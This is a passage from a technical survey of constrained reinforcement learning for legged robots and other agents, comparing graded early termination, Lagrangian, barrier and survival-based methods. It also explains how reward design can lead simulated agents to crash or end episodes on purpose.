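For the real robot, Chane-Sane and colleagues trained policies that also received a height map of the surrounding ground, then tested them on stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform nearly as high as the robot. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position on a known course, and software looked up the terrain around it, so the robot did not measure the heights itself. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts, ten for each of four training seeds.

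| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Torque violations, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task as reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Task as constraints | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style limits always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

In the first version, the robot earned reward for matching the commanded speed. In the second, its speed had to stay within 0.2 metres per second of the commanded speed, and a larger error was treated like any other violation. A constant positive reward is then enough in principle, because the robot loses a share of it whenever its speed is outside that range.

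Writing the task as constraints doubled the success rate on the sideways stairs, where the height map shows less of what lies ahead. The policy trained with a task reward often did not climb them. Overall success rose from 79.4% to 90.6%, but torque violations more than tripled, and reached 3.4% on the platform. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the policy trained with task constraints explored more unsafe behaviour to satisfy them. The maximum in the formula may be one reason. A robot that has stopped at the foot of the stairs is already breaking the speed constraint, so it can add a smaller torque violation without raising the probability of termination, and the extra torque may get it up the step.

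The last row covers style limits, such as keeping the body level. Chane-Sane and colleagues normally switch these off on uneven ground, because a robot cannot climb a platform without tilting. Leaving them on cut average success to 34.4% and raised torque violations. A limit that conflicts with the task can therefore make the robot violate other limits more.

### SoloParkour

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) removed the need for outside cameras by training the same robot to use its own depth camera. Simulating depth images is slow, so they first trained a policy on height maps with PPO and CaT. They recorded two million steps of its experience and used them to help train a second policy, whose only inputs are depth images and readings from the robot's own sensors. They trained this second policy with an off-policy algorithm related to TD3.

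Reusing old data is a problem for CaT because a δ calculated early in training reflects an outdated cap and running maximum. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore store the size of each violation and recalculate δ whenever the algorithm draws that step from memory.

They also take the square root of each violation before normalising it, which makes δ less sensitive to rare extremes. Suppose a few crashes push the running maximum for torque from 3 Nm to 30 Nm. Under the original formula, the δ for an excess of 0.6 Nm falls tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005. With square roots, it falls from about 0.11 to 0.035, so an ordinary violation still has a noticeable probability of termination.

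In 20 trials per obstacle on the real robot, the finished policy climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times the robot's height, in 85% of trials. It jumped a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under an obstacle 20 cm above the ground in all 20. In simulation, the robot exceeded the torque limit less than 4% of the time on most levels. That figure counts only successful runs, so it leaves out those where the robot fell or got stuck, which would probably have the worst violations. Without CaT in the second stage, the robot got further through the obstacles but broke its limits much more often, and the researchers judged those policies unsuitable for the real robot.

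On the hardware, the policy respected the motors' limits but probably exceeded the current the battery could supply, and the batteries seem to have been damaged during the experiments. Neither the simulation nor the list of constraints included the battery. A policy trained to work close to its stated limits may well exceed one that the designer forgot.

### Keeping the rewards positive

Negative rewards make graded termination attractive to the agent, just as they do with an ordinary termination flag. If the expected return is −10, a violation with δ = 0.25 raises it to −7.5. CaT therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. SoloParkour adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step, then sets any negative total to zero.

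*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, October 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk over lunar terrain and bring the end of its arm to a commanded position and angle. The reward includes a bonus of exp(−P/μ), where P is the power the robot uses and μ is a constant, instead of a penalty that grows with P. The bonus is 1 when the robot uses no power and shrinks towards 0 as it uses more.

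They argue that the factor 1 − δ shrinks a penalty just when the robot breaks a limit, and that the same violent movements tend to use a lot of power and exceed the limits on torque and speed. That is true, but the factor also shrinks the bonus, so a robot that breaks a limit has less reason to save power under either design. The bonus is better because it keeps the total reward from ever being negative, so a higher δ can never increase the return.

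### One running maximum for different phases

The running maximum causes trouble when a task has several phases that call for different behaviour. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues found this problem while training a simulated spacecraft to capture a tumbling satellite. The spacecraft has to approach the satellite, press its two arms against opposite faces, and hold on by friction while it stops the rotation. A single policy controls the whole sequence.

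While it holds the satellite, the spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second. To get there, it has to move at about 0.1. If one limit of 0.01 applies throughout, every approach is a violation of 0.09, and the running maximum settles near that value. During capture, a harmful excess drift of 0.01 then gives

δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03

so the limit has little force in the phase for which the designer wrote it.

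Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replace it with two limits, each with its own running maximum. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 metres per second applies only while the arms touch the satellite. The same drift is now among the worst violations of the tight limit, so with a cap of 0.5 it gives a δ of about 0.5. The original cap of 0.25 would have given 0.25, so half of the new δ comes from the higher cap.

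The tight limit has to be switched off completely before contact. If it were phased in gradually, the high speed of the approach would count toward its running maximum. Limits on the satellite's own rotation also have to be off until contact. The satellite tumbles throughout the approach, when the spacecraft can do nothing about it, so a limit that was always active would reduce the reward from the first step of every episode.

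With the two separate limits, the policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. The success rate was 23.8% for an alternative that used one limit, which switched from loose to tight on contact, and kept a single running maximum. This alternative completed every approach and made contact every time, but it failed afterwards in most trials because the spacecraft drifted almost five times as fast as under the full method. Too little pressure during capture would produce this kind of drift.

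The calculation may not fully explain the result of the comparison, though. An approach at 0.1 metres per second violates the loose limit by only 0.02, so normal approaches should have inflated the shared maximum much less than in the example. Larger swings in speed during training may account for the difference. The 1,000 trials also vary only the satellite and its starting motion, not the training run. When the researchers removed two other parts of their design, the single-limit version improved to 36.9%, which suggests that some of the variation has other causes.

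A designer can check for this problem by recording the largest violation of each limit separately for each phase. If a limit's largest violations differ by a factor of ten between phases, violations in the phase with the smaller values end the episode with about a tenth of the intended probability.

### Violations that remain worth committing

A soft limit puts a price on each violation, and the price of a small one may be less than the robot gains from it. For a violation that lasts, the robot comes out ahead if it multiplies the reward per step by more than

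[1 − γ(1 − δ)]/[(1 − γ)(1 − δ)]

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the reward would have to be more than six times as high. With δ = 0.001, an increase of just over 10% would be enough.

Breaking a limit can also raise a robot's return by getting it to its reward sooner. Suppose a robot receives no reward until it reaches a target and a constant reward from then on. If exceeding its speed limit halves the journey time, the violation raises its return whenever δ is less than 1 − γ, or 1% in this case. With a cap of 0.25, this holds for any violation smaller than 4% of the running maximum.

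The lunar robot faced a conflict of this kind. Its base could move at no more than 0.25 metres per second, each episode lasted 10 seconds, and some targets were 2.5 metres ahead. At that speed, it would need the whole episode to walk to those targets. The arm's reach shortens the walk somewhat, but a robot that arrives at the last moment collects very little reward for being at the target.

In 5,000 simulated episodes, the robot exceeded its speed limit 11.58% of the time, about half the 21.79% for a policy trained without that limit. It exceeded the knee torque limit only 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without any soft limits. The robot could evidently do its job with less torque, but it could not reach distant targets promptly at a lower speed.

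Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say the remaining violations are expected because soft limits are strong preferences, not guarantees. They also note that the share of time in violation does not measure how far the robot exceeded the limit. The robot never broke a hard limit in those episodes, and the simulation continued after every violation, so early stopping cannot have hidden any. The rate of speeding rose to 15.14% on steep hills.

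Raising the cap would reduce the speeding but would probably lead to more missed targets. Longer episodes or closer targets would remove the conflict. A designer can check before training whether the task can be done within the limits with some time to spare, which here takes one multiplication.

If the task allows it, the simplest remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the policy has to meet. The satellite-capture policy trained with a joint torque limit of 5 Nm, although the motors can deliver 39 or 13 Nm, depending on the joint. It also trained with a limit of 0.02 radians per second on the satellite's remaining rotation, while the test for success allowed 0.03.

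Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, build such a margin into the formula. They object that CaT gives no signal until the robot has broken a limit, so their δ starts to rise at 70% of the limit. For an arm joint with a limit of 4 Nm and a cap of 0.5, a torque of 3.4 Nm gives δ = 0.375. This heavily penalizes a permitted action and makes the effective limit closer to 2.8 Nm.

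In simulation, their humanoid's upper body moved much more smoothly than under CaT, with an average action rate of 0.65 compared with 1.63. A version without the early warning still reached 0.83, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. Their method also sets separate limits for the upper and lower body, with much tighter ones for the arms, and applies at least the full cap as soon as the robot crosses a limit. Under CaT, δ starts from zero there, so very small violations are barely penalized.

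## Choosing between termination and an explicit cost constraint

A designer who uses graded termination chooses how heavily to penalize violations, but cannot tell in advance how often the trained robot will break a limit. With a constrained MDP, the designer specifies an acceptable cost, and the learning algorithm searches for a penalty that achieves it.

### How explicit methods work

Most explicit methods put a penalty on cost and adjust its size during training. In the standard form, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, the agent learns from the reward

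r − ηc

where c is the cost of the step and η, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost J with the budget d and updates the price. A typical rule is

η ← max(0, η + κ(J − d))

where κ is a step size. With a budget of 25 and κ = 0.01, a cost of 45 raises η by 0.2, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The price settles when the cost equals the budget, or at zero if the policy stays within the budget anyway.

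Adjusting the multiplier helps when no fixed penalty works, as in Massiani and colleagues' example, where the designer wants to allow a risky action 10% of the time. The multiplier moves back and forth around the critical penalty of 10, so the agent can average 10% risky actions over many updates, although the policy at any one moment may be far from that rate. The PID-Lagrangian, a common refinement, damps these swings by also reacting to how fast the cost is changing.

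*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that, with unlimited data, the procedure converges to the best policy within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) caution in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that, with neural networks, the procedure does not guarantee that the average cost meets the budget.

Other methods avoid the multiplier. CPO, a *trust-region* method, limits how much each update can change the policy and, within that limit, looks for the highest-reward policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. P3O subtracts a penalty of w × max(J − d, 0), with a fixed weight w, so the penalty is zero when the policy is within the budget. CRPO improves the reward while costs are acceptable and otherwise reduces a cost, choosing one at random if several are too high. *ECO* (2026), a study of energy-efficient humanoid walking, compares P3O, CRPO and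 two other methods and adopts PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjusted multiplier.

All of these methods have to predict how a change in the policy will affect future cost. They usually do this with a *cost critic*, a second value function that estimates future cost rather than future reward, whereas termination needs only the ordinary value function.

### Eleven constraints on seven robots

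Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used three reward terms and 11 explicit constraints to train walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. Some constraints limit how often an event may happen, such as a joint exceeding its torque limit or the body touching the ground. Others limit an average, such as how fast the feet slip. The limit for most of the events was 0.025, or 2.5% of the time. The algorithm divides this by 1 − γ to get a discounted budget, which is 2.5 for γ = 0.99.

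They add a *logarithmic barrier* to the objective for each constraint:

log(d − J)/t

where t sets how sharply the barrier rises near the limit. Its slope acts as a multiplier of 1/[t(d − J)]. With t = 100, the multiplier is only 0.01 when the cost is 1 below the budget, but it reaches 1 when the cost is 0.01 below. A constraint with plenty of room therefore has almost no effect on training.

The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the budget, as it usually does for an untrained policy. Kim and colleagues therefore set a temporary limit just above the current cost, at J + 0.02d, and lower it as the cost falls until it reaches the budget. If the budget is 2.5 and the policy's cost is 40, the temporary limit is 40.05.

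They also replaced the separate cost critics with one network that predicts every cost. With ten constraints, this reduced the number of parameters from a million to 100,000 and the critics' share of computing time from about 25% to 10%. The final reward was similar.

The same algorithm settings worked for all seven robots. Kim and colleagues changed only one reward coefficient and the limits that depend on a robot's size and build, such as how high it must lift its feet. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data, one real robot's joints exceeded their torque limits 0.2% of the time. In a smaller exercise, stopping a simulated robot from slipping and bumping its body while it trotted took three training runs with constraints and nine with reward penalties, where fixing one problem tended to worsen another.

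The method still needs some tuning. With t raised to 1,000, the robot's unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. With t at 10, the robot stayed far inside every limit but followed its speed commands less well.

### Recent comparisons of explicit methods

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven explicit methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps, usually with ten random seeds, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table gives the share of the 24 settings in which each method was safe, and the number in which it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

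| Method | Safe | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS (trust region) | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with PID-Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with the remaining budget as an input | 25% | 1 |
| PPO, ignoring costs | 12% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but rarely earned the most reward. This ranking partly reflects tuning. On one task, lowering a general PPO setting that limits the size of each update raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods from 25–34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS.

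Other benchmarks rank the methods differently. On tasks with hard constraints, *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian often ended up with low reward, poor safety or both, while CPO and a trust-region Lagrangian sometimes became safer but earned very little reward. On operations research problems, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) finds that methods combining a trust region with a Lagrange multiplier do better, and that off-policy Lagrangian methods are less consistent. A designer who chooses an explicit constraint will therefore probably need to try more than one algorithm.

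Tomilin and colleagues did not include early termination. A fair comparison with termination also has to account for the two approaches measuring different things.

### Adding up violations or surviving them

A cost budget limits the sum of the violations. Termination makes each violation reduce the chance that later rewards count. Two policies with the same expected cost can therefore rank very differently under termination.

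Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, without discounting, and every step over the limit has a cost of 1. The first policy stays within the limit in 19 episodes out of 20, but in the other it exceeds the limit for 100 steps in a row, starting at step 501. The second exceeds the limit on five single steps in every episode, at steps 101, 301, 501, 701 and 901. Both have an expected cost of 5 per episode.

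The table compares them under a budget, termination at the first violation, and graded termination, in which the episode continues after each violating step with probability exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

| | Rare, long violations | Frequent, brief violations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 5 |
| Return under a budget of 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Return if the first violation terminates | 975 | 100 |
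| Return under graded termination | 975 | 788 |
| Chance of surviving a whole episode, graded | 95% | 61% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 50 | 5 |

The two policies have the same expected cost, so the budget does not distinguish between them. A multiplier does not either, since it lowers both returns by 5η. Termination strongly favours the policy with rare, long violations, because an agent can lose its future reward only once. After 30 violating steps in a row, the chance that the episode is still running is only 5%, so the next 70 steps barely change the return.

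Whether that ranking is right depends on how violations cause damage. Five brief torque peaks may do no harm, while 100 steps at the same torque may burn out a motor. In that case the designer needs to limit the quantity in the last row of the table, which neither a budget on the average nor termination controls. The learner may still shorten a long violation under graded termination, because it estimates the value of each state from that point on, and recovering sooner raises that value.

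A budget, by contrast, can be too lenient on brief, severe events. In their study of satellite capture, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues value termination because it prevents the agent from offsetting a hard impact with good behaviour elsewhere in the episode. Under a budget of 25, a policy can use the whole allowance on impacts and still satisfy the constraint.

### Survival as a constraint

It is natural to ask which constrained problem, if any, graded termination solves. Milosevic and colleagues answer this for a general class of methods that they call *stochastic decision horizons*. In their experiments, a step with cost c has the continuation probability

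α = exp(−λc)

where λ sets how severely a violation counts. With several constraints, c is the sum of the violations. The learning target multiplies the reward and the discount factor by α, as CaT does by 1 − δ. Over an episode, the probabilities multiply to exp(−λG), where G is the total cost so far.

Discounting itself has an interpretation in terms of survival. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to an episode that stops at random with probability 1% after each step. Let T be the random step at which it stops, and let B be 1 if the agent has survived its violations up to and including T, and 0 otherwise. The constrained problem is then

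maximise E[B × r] subject to Pr(B = 1) ≥ ρ

where r is the reward at step T and ρ is the required probability of survival.

A Lagrange multiplier η adds η(Pr(B = 1) − ρ) to the objective. Since the probability that B equals 1 is also the average of B, the objective becomes

E[B × r] + η(E[B] − ρ) = E[B × (r + η)] − ηρ

The last term is the same for every policy, so the multiplier has the same effect as adding η to every reward. A survival bonus therefore acts as a multiplier for a constraint on falling, and Reda and colleagues were in effect trying three multipliers when they trained their walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5.

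A designer may therefore not need a separate multiplier. If the reward is 1 minus an effort between 0 and 1, the constant 1 already rewards survival. To achieve a particular ρ, the algorithm would have to estimate the survival probability and adjust η, which takes one extra critic regardless of the number of limits. Milosevic and colleagues describe this procedure but keep η fixed in their main experiments, so they have not shown that it reaches a chosen survival level.

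The survival probability is also an average over the random stopping time, which gives early steps more weight. A policy that always survives for 300 steps and then always fails has a survival probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. So ρ = 0.95 does not mean that 19 episodes in 20 finish without failure, since this policy fails in every episode that runs past 300 steps.

### When survival and cost agree

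Milosevic and colleagues use a simple example to prove that survival does not control cost. An agent makes one choice. With probability q it takes an action of cost M, and otherwise it takes an action without cost. Nothing further happens. Its survival probability is

1 − q(1 − exp(−λM))

and its expected cost is qM. For λ = 0.1, the table gives the values of q that keep survival at 90%.

| Cost of the bad action, M | Probability, q | Expected cost |
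|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 1,000 |

An action with a cost of 100 already ends the episode almost with certainty, so raising its cost a hundredfold has almost no further effect on the agent's chance of survival. The expected cost, however, grows without limit as the action's cost rises.

The two criteria do agree in one special case. Suppose that the total cost G at the random stopping time follows an exponential distribution with mean τ, so that the probability of reaching a cost of b or more is exp(−b/τ). The expected discounted cost is then τ, and the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ). The cost is therefore within a budget d exactly when

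survival ≥ 1/(1 + λd)

For λ = 0.1 and a budget of 25, this means a survival probability of at least 1/3.5, or 0.286. That does not mean 71% of episodes end in a real failure. With λ = 0.01, the same budget corresponds to a survival probability of 0.8.

To check for this case, a designer can run a policy and plot the probability of reaching each total cost on a logarithmic scale. The plot should be a straight line that starts at a probability of 1. Milosevic and colleagues did this with unconstrained policies on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. A simulated ant and a two-legged "half-cheetah" came closest, with fitted lines starting at about 0.8. For a car that must press buttons, the line was almost straight but started at about 0.2, because the car often had no violations before the stopping time.

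### Results on muscles and on Safety Gymnasium

The main application is a simulated human body with 90 muscles. The reward is 1 minus muscular effort, and the continuation probability falls when the body violates limits on walking speed, ground force, joint torque or the number of active muscles. Milosevic and colleagues compared their algorithm, VT-MPO, with an earlier method that raises the weight on effort when the recent return is high and lowers it when the return drops. They judged both by how closely the gait matched human recordings.

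VT-MPO's best average match was 62.9%, after 21 million training steps, compared with 64.6% after 90 million for the earlier method. Milosevic and colleagues warn that these are the best points observed and do not measure how fast either method learns. The two scores are also well within the spread over three training runs. VT-MPO's steadier training curves are a more useful result, and on a simpler version of the task it also fluctuated much less than two PID-Lagrangian methods. Setting it up required an extensive search, though, for the limits that gave the most human-like gait.

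On Safety Gymnasium, the fairest comparison is between VT-MPO and MPO-PID, because both are based on MPO. VT-MPO uses survival, while MPO-PID uses an adjusted multiplier. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost, after a million steps with a cost budget of 25.

| Task | VT-MPO | MPO-PID |
|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 829; 1.3 | 543; 33.7 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 2,021; 1.6 | 2,498; 47.9 |
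| Humanoid with a speed limit | 2,683; 0.3 | 2,500; 1.1 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 1,293; 0.2 | 1,269; 76.7 |
| Racing car on a circle | 1.0; 7.3 | 1.0; 9.8 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 1.8; 13.4 | 2.4; 30.0 |
| Point robot driving to goals | 15.6; 59.6 | 12.9; 29.5 |
| Car pressing buttons | 15.5; 303 | 0.5; 61.8 |

VT-MPO met the budget on six tasks and MPO-PID on two. On the last two tasks in the table, VT-MPO earned more reward than MPO-PID but had two and five times its cost. On the button task, VT-MPO's cost was higher than unconstrained MPO's cost of 250. A second survival-based algorithm, AS-SAC, stayed within the budget on the ant, the humanoid and the racing car and earned far more reward than VT-MPO, but it also exceeded the budget on the goal and button tasks.

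When trained longer, for three million steps, AS-SAC met the budget on the goal task with a reward of 18.1, but on the button task it met the budget only by collecting no reward. The best results from SafePO, a library of safe-learning algorithms, met the budget on all eight tasks after ten million steps. They also had higher rewards than either survival-based algorithm on the six tasks where VT-MPO met the budget. The main advantage of the survival-based algorithms on this benchmark may therefore be that they learn from fewer steps.

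Milosevic and colleagues argue that the shape of the cost distribution predicts where survival works, but the evidence is thin. Survival did well on the ant and half-cheetah, which fit the special case, and badly on the button task, which does not. However, it also did well on the humanoid, the racing car and the box-pushing robot, which do not fit the special case, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about the hopper.

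A simpler explanation is that a walker can obey a speed limit on nearly every step by slowing down, while a car that must cross a crowded floor cannot easily avoid every hazard. Similarly, in OmniSafe's tests, early-terminated PPO did well on most speed-limit tasks but used up its budgets on the navigation tasks.

### Criteria for a designer

The choice depends first on whether the limited quantity accumulates over an episode. Fuel use, battery drain and radiation exposure do, so whatever the robot uses early is unavailable later. These quantities need an explicit cost, and if the limit applies to every episode, the policy also needs to observe how much of the budget remains. A torque limit has no such cumulative budget, so a designer who allows 25 steps of violation has to invent that number, which termination makes unnecessary.

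Some tasks cannot be completed without violations. In Sun and colleagues' rectangle, for example, the agent must cross a costly border to leave. An explicit cost budget suits these tasks best. Graded termination can also work if the necessary violations lose less reward than they make possible, but it gives the designer less control over how many extra violations the policy commits.

If an untrained policy breaks the limits on nearly every step, graded termination with low caps can still work, as can a multiplier that starts near zero. In that case, barrier methods need something like the temporary limits of Kim and colleagues. If the initial policy can already avoid violations for a while, plain termination is worth trying first.

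The number of constraints affects both computing time and tuning. In tests by Kim and colleagues, CPO's update time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, while their barrier method took about as long as training without any. In their lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues object that methods with cost critics become harder to implement and less stable as constraints are added. Sharing one critic reduces computing time, but the largest set used with the cost-critic methods here is still 11 constraints, compared with more than 60 for CaT. CaT also beat N-P3O on the same robot.

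The exponential formula sums the violations, whereas CaT takes their maximum, so a designer who uses the exponential formula with many limits may have to reduce λ.

When a regulator or customer has set a risk level, such as one fall in 20 episodes, the designer should constrain that quantity. A budget on average cost does not limit the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested five explicit-constraint methods with a budget of 25 on a task in which a point robot drives to goals. CPO's average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, and it earned little reward. Three other methods earned about nine times as much reward, but their average costs were around 50, and their costs in the worst tenth of episodes were 110 to 134.

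Constraining the worst tenth directly did not work on this task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, but the reward collapsed before any of them brought the cost of the worst tenth within the budget. On two locomotion tasks, even an ordinary Lagrangian trained with a lower budget succeeded. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that these methods work only if the policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding most of the time. If it cannot, the designer may have to change the task or the hardware.

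Safety may matter during training as well as afterwards. Kim and colleagues set safe exploration aside because their robots trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On real hardware, neither termination nor a cost constraint is enough by itself. Termination can discourage violations only after some have occurred, and OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports that violations under CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fluctuate strongly during training.

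A separate safety controller that overrides dangerous actions can prevent violations from the start of training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares an override that checks one step ahead with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same check. On a simulated quadrotor, the best policy trained with the penalty had a hard-violation rate of 35% and the final one had 59%, while the override by design allowed no hard violations. The override requires a model good enough to predict the next step and a safe action to fall back on. A designer who has neither should keep early training in simulation.

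## When the policy learns to end the episode

When an agent can expect only negative future reward, it gains by ending the episode, so it can learn to crash or fall. This can happen even if the best possible policy completes the task, because an untrained policy would earn much less reward by continuing than a skilled one.

### A car that learns to crash

Suppose a simulated car is 50 steps from its goal. It receives a reward of −0.1 on each step, 10 on arrival and −1 for a crash, which ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted, and the episode also ends after 50 steps. A successful drive returns 10 − 5 = 5. An attempt that uses all 50 steps without arriving or crashing returns −5, and one that hits the nearest wall immediately returns about −1.

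If an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise runs out of time, its expected return is

5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

Trying to reach the goal gives a higher average return than the −1 from crashing only when the probability of success, p, is above 0.4. A car that reaches the goal in one attempt out of a hundred averages −4.9 by trying, so it does better to crash.

The learner can reach the immediate crash gradually, through ordinary trial and error, because crashing slightly earlier always gives a slightly higher return. A crash at step t returns −0.1t − 1, which is −5 at step 40, −3 at step 20 and −2 at step 10. Getting closer to the goal brings no such gradual improvement, because a car that gets most of the way there and runs out of time returns −5, the same as one that drove in circles.

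When the car crashes early, it also stops collecting experience that could teach it to drive, just as lava near the start of a maze keeps an agent from seeing the rest.

Longer episodes make this worse. If failed attempts run for 200 steps, each returns −20, and driving beats crashing only when p exceeds 0.76. A designer might well lengthen the episodes to give the car more time to find the goal, but this would also make crashing more attractive.

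Driving is still the best policy in this example as long as the goal is less than 110 steps away. Beyond that, even a perfect driver returns less than −1. More training may help a car that got stuck when the goal was 50 steps away, but at 150 steps it would only make the crash more certain.

### Wolves, road runners and published driving rewards

A game in which wolves hunt sheep used the same three reward values: 10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a rock and −0.1 for each second without a catch. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an English summary of a Chinese news article that cites one of the designers, the wolves got worse at catching sheep over 20,000 training iterations, and one learned to run into a rock. A collision carries the same penalty as ten seconds without a catch, so a wolf that expects to chase for longer than that and catch nothing scores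 higher by hitting the rock.

The designer blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training. That is better explained by a learner stuck on a poor solution than by a reward function under which crashing is the best policy. The story includes no catch rates, so it is unclear how fully the wolf recovered.

In the Atari game Road Runner, agents die on purpose for a different reason. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent dies because it can keep collecting reward afterward, not to escape a time penalty. Setting the termination flag at each lost life would exclude the replayed level's reward from the learning target and so remove the incentive to die.

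*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates undiscounted returns for the reward functions of nine papers on self-driving cars. It compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The crash had the higher return in seven of the nine. This can happen even without a time cost, if the car earns more on the first half of the journey than it loses in the crash. In the driving example above, crashing halfway also has the higher return, at −3.5 compared with −5 for sitting still for 50 steps.

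Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. The two are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash halfway)

where G is the return and p is the share of trips that succeed. If parking returned 0 in the driving example, p would be 3.5/8.5, or 41%. That is one crash for every 1.2 route lengths, or every 6 km on a 5 km route.

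None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

These are calculations, not observations of trained cars. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour the papers reported, perhaps because designers adjust their rewards by trial and error until such behaviour goes away. All eight groups that described their design process had used trial and error. Rewards tuned this way may stop working with another algorithm or a longer training run.

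Language models that write training environments can also combine penalties with early termination. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows part of a humanoid task that the coding model Codex wrote. At each step, the robot loses 3 points per metre that its base is below 1.10 m, and 2 points for each body part, other than the feet, that touches something. The episode ends when the base drops below 0.85 m or the force of a non-foot contact exceeds 10 newtons.

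The paper criticises this termination rule as too broad because it does not clearly separate recoverable dips from falls. The combination could also encourage deliberate falls. A robot crouching at 0.90 m loses 0.6 per step, a discounted total of 60 at γ = 0.99 if it stays there, and it can stop the loss by sinking another 5 cm to end the episode. Whether that raises its return depends on how much positive reward accompanies the penalties.

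### The sign of a learned reward

The same fault can appear when nobody has written a reward at all. In *adversarial imitation*, the learner receives recordings of an expert. A classifier called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy, and the policy earns more for steps with a high D. Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common:

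| Reward | Sign | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | −2.20 |

Many implementations leave the reward after termination at zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the first formula then favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, whatever the expert did.

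In their example, an expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. Suppose the policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The step back gets zero reward because the expert never takes it. Under the always-positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for each step from A to B and 1.10 for the step to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the policy gets a higher return by delaying the goal.

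An always-negative reward creates the opposite incentive, to end the episode early, and the mixed formula can do the same. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy policy from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that at this stage agents commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

They also measured how well a policy can do when it learns from the reward's sign alone. They fixed D at 0.5, so a simulated hopper received a constant reward of 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On a task where falling ends the episode, a fairly good score is therefore weak evidence that imitation has worked.

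*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in a set of small navigation tasks. With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards did well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In the GoToDoor task, which can end in several ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes than neutral rewards but also a lower success rate, so judging by episode length alone would have been misleading.

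*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tests for learned rewards, includes two tasks that isolate the problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a terminal state. Every reward is 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

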